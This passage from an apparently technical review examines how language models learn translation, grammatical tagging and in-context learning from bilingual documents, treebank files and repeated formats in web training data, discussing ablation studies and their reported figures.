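The entropy of a document's language mix is zero if the document is in one language and highest if it is split evenly between languages. The researchers kept every document with an entropy above 0.1 as a candidate, which was about 5% of the corpus. If they used the natural logarithm, a document passes this threshold when slightly more than 2% of it is in the second language. They then used Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, to check the candidates, and this confirmed about 2% of the corpus as bilingual.

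The same model sorted these documents into three types. *Parallel* documents, 14% of the total, give the same content in both languages. Many of the French ones were doctoral theses with two abstracts, online dictionary entries or Airbnb listings. *Code-switching* documents, 72%, mix languages without systematic translation, and include pages from Pinterest and forums. The remaining 14% contained unrelated text in the two languages, such as an English article with a French notice about installing Flash Player.

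Shao and colleagues trained four models from scratch for each language pair, all with 1.35 billion weights and the same number of training steps. They tested translation with five worked examples in the prompt, and got these BLEU scores:

| Direction | All data | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
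| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average, as reported | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three averages seem to be wrong, as the scores above them average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The pattern is the same either way. Removing 2% of the documents lowered the BLEU score by more than half, and restoring the parallel ones, which are about 0.3% of the corpus, recovered most of the loss. Restoring the code-switching documents recovered much less, though there were about five times as many of them. The recovery therefore depended on having documents with the same content in both languages, rather than on the amount of mixed-language text.

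Shao and colleagues call the contribution of code-switching minimal, which is true for German, but the Spanish-to-English score nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 16.0, and French improved by 3 to 5 points. One possible reason for these gains is that the category is broad. It includes articles with foreign quotations, and each document gets only one type, so a long English article that translates a single French sentence might well count as code-switching. Most of the examples from GPT-2's training text look like this. Some of the improvement could therefore come from translations that the sorting missed, though that doesn't explain why German gained nothing.

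### Copying English and mistranslating it

A low translation score can mean that a model didn't write in the target language or that it translated badly. To separate these failures, Shao and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs from English-to-German translation, used Llama 3.3 to identify the language of each, and recalculated BLEU for only the German ones.

| Training data | Outputs in German | BLEU on German outputs |
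|---|---|---|
| All data | 86.6% | 17.4 |
| Parallel restored | 89.7% | 17.8 |
| No bilingual documents | 43.6% | 7.70 |
| Code-switching restored | 45.2% | 6.21 |

(A caption in the paper gives 25.1 and 18.5 as the BLEU scores with and without bilingual documents, but the table and the main text agree on 17.4 and 7.70.)

Without bilingual documents, the model wrote German less than half the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English sentence. It could write German, having been trained on 60 billion tokens of it, but the prompt seems not to have cued it to do so, even with five example translations. The training documents almost never went from English into German, so an English sentence was most likely to be followed by more English. Restoring the code-switching documents, where the language does change, hardly helped. The model seems to have needed examples of text followed by its translation.

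When the model did write German, it translated badly, which suggests a weaker mapping. Shao and colleagues read 100 of these outputs and found that they usually kept the main idea but lost detail. The translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" omitted "immediately", and another changed a hero to "his kids and his wife" into a hero to his family and his wife.

Both failures mattered about equally. BLEU is not a simple average over sentences, but we can make a rough estimate by counting English outputs as zero. The full model would then score 0.866 × 17.4, or about 15. Reducing only its share of German outputs to 43.6% would lower this to about 7.6, and reducing only their BLEU score to 7.70 would lower it to about 6.7.

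The cue and the mapping cannot be separated completely. The models wrote German for different sentences, and one model's sentences may have been easier. A model with a weak mapping may also be more likely to copy the English, because it gives no German continuation a high probability. A weak mapping could therefore also explain some of the missing German.

### What the model learned from separate languages

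On most of the other tests, removing the bilingual documents changed little. Shao and colleagues conclude that monolingual text is largely enough for understanding and reasoning across languages. Some of their tests support this better than others:

| Test | All data | No bilingual documents | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD (questions across languages) | 30.4 | 27.5 | near 0 |
| MLQA (questions across languages) | 21.7 | 23.2 | near 0 |
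| XStoryCloze (story endings, Spanish) | 62.3 | 61.6 | 50 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, German) | 44.5 | 43.4 | 33 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations, German) | 34.8 | 35.0 | 25 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrases, German) | 51.9 | 52.0 | about 50 |
| ARC (science questions, German) | 22.9 | 24.1 | 25 |

The models scored close to chance on the German paraphrases and science questions, so those scores could hardly have fallen. The story and HellaSwag scores are more meaningful, but each question in those tests is in a single language. A model could answer the German ones using only what it had learned from German text, without connecting German to English.

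The question-answering tests require both languages. In MLQA, the model has to use a passage in one language to answer a question in the other, and its score did not fall. In the researchers' version of XQuAD, the answer also has to be in the language of the question, and the score fell by about a tenth. This fits the translation results, since the model seems to have been better at understanding across languages than at writing across them.

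The model's internal representations provide more direct evidence. Shao and colleagues took 3,000 translated sentence pairs and 2,000 translated word pairs, and checked how often the representation of one item was closest to that of its translation. At layer 12, in the middle of the network, the model trained without bilingual documents matched 92.5% of sentences, compared with 93.7% for the full model. For words, the figures were 55.1% and 68.7%. The losses were larger at layer 6, at 4.7 points for sentences and 21 for words, so the paper's statement that sentence matching fell by less than 2% does not hold at that layer.

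Even so, a model that had seen almost no translations matched more than half of the words, so it learned quite a lot of the mapping bottom-up. The languages share an alphabet, many names and much vocabulary, which must help. But at layer 0, where the model has done little processing, it matched only 8.3% of words, so shared spelling is probably not the whole explanation. Words for the same thing also tend to appear in similar contexts in each language, which is how earlier researchers built dictionaries from unpaired text. The unsupervised system that scored 33.5 BLEU in GPT-2's time shows that a purpose-built method can translate fairly well without parallel documents.

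Shao and colleagues think that translation suffers because it needs precise word matches, while understanding needs only the general meaning of a sentence. This is plausible, but the two matching tests differ in difficulty. A news sentence contains many clues, and a rough idea of half its words might be enough to pick it out from 3,000 others. The high sentence scores may therefore come from the same imperfect word knowledge, combined across the words in a sentence.

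### Moving the translations around

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, added translations and varied where they appeared. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English web text, including about 4.5 billion tokens of Indonesian–English and Chinese–English sentence pairs. Each sentence in a pair followed a label such as "Indonesian:" or "English:", a format borrowed from the PaLM study. The table gives zero-shot BLEU scores for Indonesian.

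| Added data | Indonesian to English | English to Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 2.49 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 5.92 | 2.38 |
| Pairs split up, throughout training | 14.69 | 1.98 |
| Pairs together, throughout training | 27.48 | 21.95 |
| Pairs together, at the start | 5.57 | 7.42 |
| Pairs together, at the end | 35.36 | 35.91 |

In the split-pair control, the model read the same sentences, but a random English sentence followed each Indonesian one. This nearly halved its score for translating into English and almost eliminated translation into Indonesian. What the model learned therefore depended heavily on having each translation next to its original.

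Timing also mattered. When the pairs came first, the model learned to translate and then lost the ability completely as it trained on ordinary web text. Its scores in the table are from the point in training when it translated best. When the pairs came last, the model usually translated best. Web pages with translations are normally scattered through training, so a model is unlikely to forget them all this way. Still, a model can evidently train on billions of tokens of translations and end up unable to translate. Qorib and colleagues could run each arrangement only once, but most of these differences are too large to be noise.

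They also trained some models on pairs in one direction only. A model trained from English to Indonesian scored 44.19 in that direction and 0.07 in reverse, where it often produced nonsense. So the mapping that a model learns from ordered pairs doesn't work in reverse. Natural web text presumably contains enough of both orders to avoid the problem.

Qorib and colleagues also looked at the incidental translations in their ordinary web text. They listed words and their translations from test sentences, then searched the training data for places where a word and its translation appeared within the same 2,048 tokens. Among Indonesian and Chinese words of similar frequency, a model trained without the added pairs was better at translating those that had appeared near their translations.

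This is a good way to separate the effect of translations from the effect of the amount of foreign text, but the evidence is only a correlation. Some Indonesian words are spelled the same in English, so they would count as appearing near their translations and also be easy to translate. Names and technical terms could have a similar effect. The model was also very bad at translating, with BLEU scores below 3 in every direction, so the analysis is about which few words it got right.

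A model can sometimes learn to translate even when translations don't share a page. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.3 billion weights on English web documents and machine translations of them. They gave one model the English and French versions as separate, unconnected documents, and it still reached 19.25 BLEU after 120 billion tokens and 22.43 after 200 billion. The French half of this corpus has the same content as the English half, which should make bottom-up matching much easier than on the ordinary web. The result shows what is possible with such a corpus, but it doesn't contradict the losses that Shao and colleagues measured on natural text.

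Joining each document to its translation gave erratic results, with a score of 0.24 after 80 billion tokens and 14.23 after 120 billion. Huang and colleagues' best result with 120 billion tokens was 34.03, which they got by training on joined documents for the first 100 billion and separate ones for the last 20 billion. Qorib and colleagues also trained on the pairs first, but their models forgot them, probably because the later text contained very little Indonesian or Chinese, whereas Huang and colleagues' second stage still contained plenty of French.

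Artificial code-switching also seems to work better than the natural kind. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, used a language model to insert words and sentences from other languages into a small corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Training on the resulting text brought the internal representations of translated text closer together, especially across different scripts. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, found a similar improvement for closely related languages. An inserted word replaces its translation, so it provides information about how the languages correspond that a bilingual Pinterest page may lack. But closer representations don't guarantee better translation, as shown by the high sentence-matching scores of the model trained without bilingual documents.

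### Whether larger models depend on translations less

In the PaLM ablations, removing translations lowered the 1-billion-weight model's score for translating into English by 59%, and the 8-billion-weight model's by only 8%. Larger models may be better at working out the mapping from text in separate languages, or they may just need fewer translations. Briakou and colleagues could detect only whole translated sentences, so dictionary entries and short quoted phrases would have stayed in the data, and a larger model could have learned more from them. The scores fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for implicit supervision.

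Another weakness of the comparison is that both models trained on the same amount of text, about 100 billion tokens, which was probably too little for the larger one. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and more web data includes more translations. If 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token corpus consists of parallel documents, that is about 30 billion tokens, or a quarter of the whole corpus that Shao and colleagues used for each language pair. Large models may therefore depend less on each translation but train on far more of them.

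Shao and colleagues trained models of only one size, and the languages they studied all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text. The dependence could well be greater for a language like Chinese, which shares little spelling with English. In the PaLM study, even the larger model trained on English alone could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet.

Recent commercial models can't settle the question either, because developers no longer have to rely on translations that happen to be on web pages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), for example, describes a public collection of about 230 million parallel documents in 406 language pairs, deliberately extracted from web text. If a model has trained on a collection like that, its ability to translate is weak evidence of what it would have learned from the pages alone.

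## Part-of-speech and name tags in web text

Researchers trained programs to annotate sentences long before chat models existed, and two kinds of annotation became standard. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb. Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places, organizations and other things. This invented sentence has both kinds of tag:

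| Word | Part of speech | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | PROPN | B-PER |
| Lopez | PROPN | I-PER |
| joined | VERB | O |
| Siemens | PROPN | B-ORG |
| and | CCONJ | O |
| moved | VERB | O |
| to | ADP | O |
| Berlin | PROPN | B-LOC |
| . | PUNCT | O |

PROPN means proper noun, CCONJ means coordinating conjunction, and ADP means adposition, a category that includes prepositions. They are three of the 17 part-of-speech tags in Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes *treebanks*, which are collections of sentences that people have annotated for grammar. In the last column, "B-" marks the beginning of a name, "I-" marks a later word in the same name, and "O" marks a word outside any name.

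Annotators invented these tags and could have chosen others. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a widely used dataset of tagged names, reserves "B-" for a name that directly follows another of the same type, so "Maria" would have been I-PER. Shao and colleagues found that a model can work out some French vocabulary from separate French and English texts, but no amount of ordinary English would reveal that annotators call "and" a CCONJ. Some tags are easier to guess, since NOUN is an English word and PUNCT looks like "punctuation", but a model needs documents that use CCONJ or B-PER, or examples in its prompt, to learn what those tags mean.

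### Tagging one word at a time

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, tested whether language models could do this kind of annotation without further training. Their prompt usually contained ten sentences, each followed by a tagged copy, and then a new sentence. They gave the model the first word of the new sentence, took the tag that the model considered most probable, added the word and tag to the prompt, and went on to the next word. If *c* is the prompt so far, *s* is the next word and *L* is the set of allowed tags, the chosen tag is

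$$\hat{\ell}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L}\;p(\ell\mid c,s)$$

For tags longer than one token, they averaged the tokens' log-probabilities. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, wrote the tags without repeating each word first, its scores fell by 84% for parts of speech and 79% for names.

The main tests used five models with 125 million to 20 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The smallest model tagged 64.4% of words with the right part of speech, and the largest, GPT-NeoX, tagged 83.6%. For names, the researchers used F1, which combines the share of real names that the model found with the share of its finds that were correct. The smallest model scored 15.5 out of 100 and GPT-NeoX scored 58.1. Given only ten tagged sentences, GPT-NeoX beat a baseline that gave each word its most common tag in the whole training set, which scored 80.8% for parts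 of speech and 47.5 for names.

Without any examples, GPT-NeoX tagged 17.2% of words correctly. According to Blevins and colleagues, random guessing would get 5.8%, but giving every word the most common tag would get 17.8%. Prompts whose examples happened to omit a tag give better evidence that the model had already learned some tags. GPT-NeoX still tagged about half of the adjectives and punctuation marks correctly when the examples didn't include ADJ or PUNCT, but it almost never tagged auxiliary verbs correctly when they didn't include AUX.

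### Shuffled tags, numbers and English words

To tag a word, a model needs to know its grammatical category and what the annotators call that category. In an idealized model, these are separate factors:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid\text{word in context})=\sum_{g}p(g\mid\text{word in context})\;p(\text{tag}\mid g)$$

where *g* ranges over the grammatical categories. A model might learn the first factor bottom-up, from how people use words. It can learn the second only from text that uses the tags. A real model need not keep the two apart, but changing the tags in the prompt is a way to alter the second factor and leave the first alone.

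Blevins and colleagues changed the labels in GPT-NeoX's prompts in three ways. They shuffled the tags among the categories, so that every noun might be marked VERB. They also tried replacing the tags with arbitrary numbers, from 11 to 27 for the parts of speech, and with English names such as "adjective" or "B-location". Each category kept the same label throughout a prompt, so the model could tell from the examples which label to use.

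| Labels | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | F1 for names |
|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 83.6 | 58.1 |
| English words | 78.1 | 56.9 |
| Numbers | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| Shuffled tags | 41.4 | 19.8 |

Shuffling the tags halved part-of-speech accuracy. In 61.4% of the errors, GPT-NeoX gave the word its normal tag instead of the one assigned in the prompt. Overall, it followed the prompt for about 41% of words, followed the tag's usual meaning for about 36%, and did neither for about 23%. This is strong evidence that GPT-NeoX had learned the tags during pretraining. Accuracy on adjectives fell almost to zero, while determiners such as "the" and "a" were hardly affected. That may be because there are few determiners, and the prompt showed most of the common ones with their new tag.

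GPT-NeoX did much better with the numbers, which had no usual meaning as tags, so it could recognize at least some categories without their names. It is unclear how much of the 62% came from this ability, because the model could also copy labels for words that appeared in the ten example sentences, such as "and" or the full stop. A lookup table built from only those sentences would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers built theirs from the full training set. Nouns are a better test, because most nouns in a new sentence are not in the examples. GPT-NeoX labeled nouns significantly better with numbers than with shuffled tags.

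Blevins and colleagues suggest that the 5.4-point gap between the original tags and the English words is the benefit of having seen tagged data in the Pile. The gap is a reasonable estimate of what the treebank tags added, but it leaves out the contribution of other documents, such as the dictionaries and grammar lessons that teach a model the word "adjective". Replacing the English words with numbers lowered performance by another 16 points. Some of that loss may have occurred because numbers tend to follow one another in order, which biases the model's predictions.

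### Tagged sentences in the Pile

The researchers then searched the Pile for the tags. A treebank file has one row for each word, with tabs between the word, its dictionary form, its tags and other details. They therefore counted how often each tag appeared at all, and how often it had a tab on both sides. The last column below multiplies their figures:

| Tag | Occurrences | Share between tabs | Approximate number between tabs |
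|---|---|---|---|
| PART (particle) | 4,573,194 | 0.09% | 4,100 |
| DET (determiner) | 1,528,722 | 0.72% | 11,000 |
| VERB | 451,447 | 4.66% | 21,000 |
| NOUN | 360,034 | 9.29% | 33,400 |
| PUNCT | 131,344 | 18.27% | 24,000 |
| CCONJ | 22,050 | 23.48% | 5,200 |

PART is common because people write "PART" in capitals for many other reasons. CCONJ has few other uses, so it is a good check on the method. Blevins and colleagues examined the CCONJ matches by hand and found that every one with tabs around it came from text in the treebank format. They took this to suggest that the tab search works for the other tags too. The search may still overcount tags such as "PART" and "NUM", which could easily be column headings in unrelated tables.

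The search found roughly 175,000 matches in total for 16 of the 17 tags, mostly because the Pile includes files from GitHub, where Universal Dependencies publishes its treebanks. About 77% of the CCONJ occurrences were in non-English documents, including ones in Finnish, German and Arabic. The tags are the same in every language, so a model that has learned some Finnish could also learn from a Finnish treebank that CCONJ marks a word meaning "and".

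The name tags were much rarer. The most common one, B-PER, appeared 5,655 times, and only 26 of the 100 occurrences the researchers read related to name tagging. Many others concerned a laboratory product called B-PER, short for Bacterial Protein Extraction Reagent. For B-ORG, 80 of 100 were relevant. Even the relevant documents seldom contained a dataset. Most of the labelled examples were single sentences in various formats, sometimes with mistakes, such as the tag "O" for SpaceX in a French sentence.

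Some documents explained the tags instead of applying them. A StackExchange post defined DET as "determiner, e.g. a, an, the", and a research paper explained which name tags can follow others. Other pages contained code that processed tags. A definition like the one for DET could in principle teach a model the name of a category it already recognizes, without any tagged sentences. The study doesn't separate the effect of such explanations from that of tagged data.

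For name tagging, English words scored 1.2 points below the original tags, which is within the margin of error. This is consistent with name tags being rare in the Pile, but the test was also less demanding because labels like "B-location" kept the "B-" and "I-" prefixes.

### Leaked examples without leaked answers

In ordinary test-set contamination, a model trains on the test questions and answers, so it can score well by reproducing the answers from memory. Blevins and colleagues took their part-of-speech test from GUM, an English treebank. They searched the Pile for the test documents and for individual lines from them and found none. GPT-NeoX therefore probably couldn't reproduce the answers, but it had trained on thousands of other sentences annotated in the same way. It could have learned from them what the tags mean, and that knowledge carries over to new sentences.

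This isn't a problem if the test is meant to show whether a model can tag new sentences, because it doesn't matter where the model learned to do so. But if the test is meant to show how much a model can learn from ten examples, the score is misleading, because the model had seen far more than ten. Removing the test sentences from the corpus, the usual remedy for contamination, wouldn't fix this. Replacing the tags with unfamiliar labels removes some of the advantage. A test drawn from the English Web Treebank could also have had ordinary contamination, since 155 of the CCONJ matches came from that treebank's test portion.

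Treebanks are an unusual case of implicit supervision because annotators made them to train programs, not just for human readers. However, the annotators had taggers in mind rather than language models pretrained on GitHub data.

Retraining GPT-NeoX without the leaked treebanks would have been very expensive, and comparison with other models is only weak evidence of the treebanks' effect. With five examples, GPT-J scored 79.0% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 66.3% for GPT-Curie, a GPT-3 model of about the same size. OPT models with up to 66 billion weights also did much worse than GPT-J, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. Differences in training data may be the reason, but Blevins and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as prompts that suited some models better.

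### Grammatical categories without their names

The label changes suggest that GPT-NeoX knew grammatical categories independently of their tags, but they don't show how it learned them. The model could have learned both a category and its name from treebank rows, such as one that marks "and" as CCONJ. Evidence for bottom-up learning has to come from categories that documents rarely label, or from text with few or no tags.

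Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied verb categories that web pages almost never mention. After "give ... to the", the next word is usually a recipient, such as "family". After "go ... to the", it is usually a place, such as "airport". They compared a small GPT-2 model's predictions after 35 verbs like "give" and 36 like "go", using copies of the model saved throughout training. By step 300 of 400,000, the model clearly treated the two groups differently. The distinction appeared about 50 steps before verbs within a group began to differ. In simple counts of neighbouring words, by contrast, differences between individual verbs appeared first. Jian and Manning conclude that language models "learn categories distributionally", and labels seem unlikely to have taught this one so early.

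Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested nouns and verbs more directly. They trained a probe to distinguish noun uses from verb uses of each of 78 English words that can be either, such as "walk". They first removed the general difference between nouns and verbs from the model's internal representations, which made the task harder. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the probe still reached 94% for a model trained on the Pile and 90% for a model trained on a modest amount of the kind of language available to children. The researchers did not search that text for tags, but it is unlikely to contain a treebank.

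Training a model on an invented language can rule out the possibility that it learned word categories from stray labels in the text. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on a language whose four main word categories exist only as rules about which words can occur together, so no text in it can name a category. The paper reports that the models generalized from the most abstract of these patterns. However, the language's grammar is far simpler than that of English.

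### Label words in newer models

Since 2022, researchers have changed the labels in many other tasks. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) did this in *Seeing the Unseen*, where the task was to detect advertisements for things like drugs, gambling and counterfeit goods. They gave Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, examples labelled with meaningful words, swapped words, or symbols such as "A" and "B". With two categories, "benign" and "illicit", meaningful labels worked best when there were fewer than 16 examples, but the other two kinds did about as well from 32 examples on. With thirteen categories, meaningful labels beat symbols at every number of examples.

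This makes sense, because with two arbitrary labels a model only has to learn which is which. With 13 labels, or the 17 part-of-speech tags, it has much more to learn from the prompt. The number of categories isn't the only factor, though. GPT-NeoX still lost 17.7 points on the CoNLL data, which has only four types of name, when numbers replaced the labels.

Results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Across eight tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy after eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% after eight wrongly labelled ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot override the meaning of label words in models of this size, because the "semantic override rate" was zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped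 one, and no answer can match both, so it is always zero. On one set of film reviews, 52.6% of the answers followed the swapped labels and 47.4% followed the usual meaning. The examples therefore had a large effect, although the model may also have been close to guessing.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the two influences by running each prompt twice, once with meaningful label words and once with those words swapped. They measured the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. If the margin is $m$ with normal labels and $m'$ with swapped ones, then

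$$R=\frac{m+m'}{2},\qquad P=\frac{m-m'}{2}$$

where *R* is the part that follows the examples and *P* is the part that follows the words' usual meaning. These are the results for four sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Weights | Normal labels | Swapped labels | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
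| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences cancel out when the labels are swapped. In the largest, the examples have more influence, and the model assigns the swapped label about 2.9 times the probability of the other. The influence of the usual meaning also grows with model size, but more slowly. The two influences are not fully independent. With labels like "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning, the largest model's margin was only 2.43, so some of the 3.90 seems to depend on using real words as labels.

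Examples also affect which labels a model considers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave four models descriptions of cats and dogs labelled with assorted nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". Given this result, GPT-NeoX's ability to use ADJ without having seen it in the prompt is somewhat surprising. Perhaps the other tags cued the whole set, which GPT-NeoX would have seen together in treebank files.

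Recent commercial models tag parts of speech accurately. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 tagged 91.5% of words correctly in an Arabic treebank with no examples, and 94.2% with ten. When it also had to get 12 finer grammatical features right, the examples helped much more, raising its score from 56.4% to 74.6%. The finer annotation rules may appear in fewer documents, which would leave more for the model to learn from the prompt. But the ten examples were the training sentences most similar to each test sentence, so some of the improvement may have come from copying.

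## Repeated formats and learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-NeoX could tag a new sentence partly because its prompt held ten tagged sentences in the same layout. Ordinary documents also repeat a layout, as in this list:

```
France: Paris
Kenya: Nairobi
Peru: Lima
Norway: Oslo
```

On its own, "Norway:" could come before a population, a football score or a postage rate. After three lines pairing countries with their capitals, "Oslo" is by far the most likely continuation. If a model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.02 without the earlier lines and 0.9 with them, its penalty falls from 3.9 to 0.1. Training on documents like this therefore rewards a model for working out the rule that the earlier lines follow.

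By convention, writers keep to one format within a list. Unlike "TL;DR:", the colon has no fixed meaning. It comes before a capital in this list, but in another document it might come before a currency or a dialling code. The consistent format gives a model reason to infer the rule from earlier lines. A model that trains on thousands of different lists might learn to do this in general, which would explain in-context learning. It would still need to know that Oslo is the capital of Norway, but it could have learned that from a travel article.

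### Corrupting parallel phrases

Prompts full of worked examples are rare on the web, but pages often contain two phrases that share a template. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, call such a pair a *parallel structure* and argue that these pairs are a major source of in-context learning. Parallel structures are unrelated to the parallel documents that contain translations. "Kenya: Nairobi" and "Peru: Lima" would be an obvious pair. A less obvious one, from a medical text, is "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013".

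To find these pairs automatically, the researchers treated each phrase as a context $c$ and a last token $x$. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, with weights $w$, and trained it for one step on the earlier phrase $(c_f, x_f)$:

$$w_f = w+\eta\,\nabla_w \log p_w(x_f\mid c_f)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $p_w$ is the probability that the model gives with weights $w$. They then measured how much this helped the model predict the end of the later phrase $(c_l, x_l)$:

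$$\alpha=\log\frac{p_{w_f}(x_l\mid c_l)}{p_w(x_l\mid c_l)}$$

The score $\alpha$ is based on the idea that training on one example of a task should help with another example of the same task. If a step of training on "Peru: Lima" raised the probability of "Oslo" after "Norway:" from 0.10 to 0.12, $\alpha$ would be 0.18.

Scoring every pair would have taken too long, so they trained on earlier phrases in batches of 128 and considered only later phrases of up to 12 tokens. A high score therefore shows that something in the batch resembled the later phrase, but not what it was. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores from training on each phrase separately.

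Next, they took the highest-scoring pairs and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, so the list above might end with "Norway: teapot". They continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on this corrupted OpenWebText text. As a control, they trained other copies on text with the same number of tokens corrupted at random.

The tests were nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, turning an adjective into a noun or copying the input. Each prompt contained 64, 96 or 128 examples. These are the average scores, in percentage points above guessing:

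| Weights | Random tokens corrupted | Other long-range dependencies corrupted | Parallel structures corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.3 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| 345 million | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

The middle column shows the effect of corrupting tokens that are easier to predict with more of the earlier text but aren't part of a parallel structure. This did less damage than corrupting parallel structures, so parallel structures seem to do more than train the model to use distant text.

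Chen and colleagues report an average loss of 51.1% from corrupting parallel structures and 1.5% from random corruption, both relative to further training on clean text. The 1.5% is an average across models, and the three larger ones scored slightly higher after random corruption than after clean text. Comparing the first and last columns of the table gives losses of 71%, 52%, 43% and 42%, from the smallest model to the largest. The effect persists in larger models, as the paper claims, but it gets proportionally smaller. This may be partly because the researchers trained the two largest models at a third of the learning rate, which would slow any unlearning.

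They also fine-tuned the corrupted models on 128 examples of each task. After that, the models trained on corrupted parallel structures did about as well as the controls, with averages within half a point of each other. So these models could still learn the tasks when training changed their weights, and the corruption had mainly damaged their ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

### Unlearning and learning

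GPT-2 could already learn from examples before the experiment, so the experiment measured how much of that ability the models lost. A model trained from scratch without parallel structures might have acquired the same ability from other patterns. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train from scratch but could not afford it.

Corrupting a phrase is also harsher than deleting it. Deleting the line about Norway removes one example that trains the model to use the lines above, while changing it to "Norway: teapot" gives the model a large penalty for using them. Chen and colleagues chose corruption because skipping these tokens would have left the existing ability in place. The 51% therefore shows that in-context learning is easy to damage by making parallel structures unreliable, not what share of it comes from those structures.

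The definition of a parallel structure is also very broad. The study's pairs include repeated text formats, basketball players followed by their positions, and pronouns followed by verbs, which is ordinary English grammar. The two halves of a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, much further than neighbouring lines of a list. The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from lists, tables and other formats that writers chose deliberately. Corrupting only those formats would be a better test of the document convention.

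Some parallel structures are exact repetitions, which a model can predict by copying. When Chen and colleagues left these intact and corrupted only the others with random tokens, performance still fell by 37.9% on average. The score on the copying task fell by 81.8%, even though the text still contained every exact repetition. They conclude that models generalize from one kind of parallel structure to another. Another possible explanation is that the random tokens taught the models to rely less on earlier text in general.

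### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided both problems for exact repetitions. They trained models with 1 billion weights from scratch on unaltered text from the Pile. Whenever two neighbouring tokens had appeared together earlier in the same stretch of text, they did not count the model's error in predicting the second one. The model still read these second tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, but was not trained to predict them.

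The aim was to discourage *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads tend to form suddenly, at about the time a model gets better at using context, and some researchers had suggested that they produce in-context learning in general. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the heads to a small number of influential training samples, many of them highly repetitive and some apparently junk.

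By the end of training, the model trained without a reward for copying was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't fully explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, a control that ignored the same number of tokens at random copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the model trained without a reward for copying.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models five examples of tasks like naming a country's capital, whose answers normally aren't in the prompt. Across 34 such tasks, the model trained without the reward averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the correct answer appeared among the examples. When the researchers excluded these cases, the first model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

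So models can learn to follow examples without much practice at exact copying. This isn't evidence against the role of repeated formats, because the intervention didn't change the useful part of a list. In the list of capitals, "Oslo" appears for the first time, so training would still fully reward predicting it.

The 7-point lead comes mainly from one training run of each model, and runs can differ a lot. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten runs of Pythia, a family of language models, at each of five sizes, with each run at a given size starting from different random weights. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights did, but at different points in training. A single small model's failure to learn from examples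 is therefore weak evidence that its training data lacked something.

### Hidden topics

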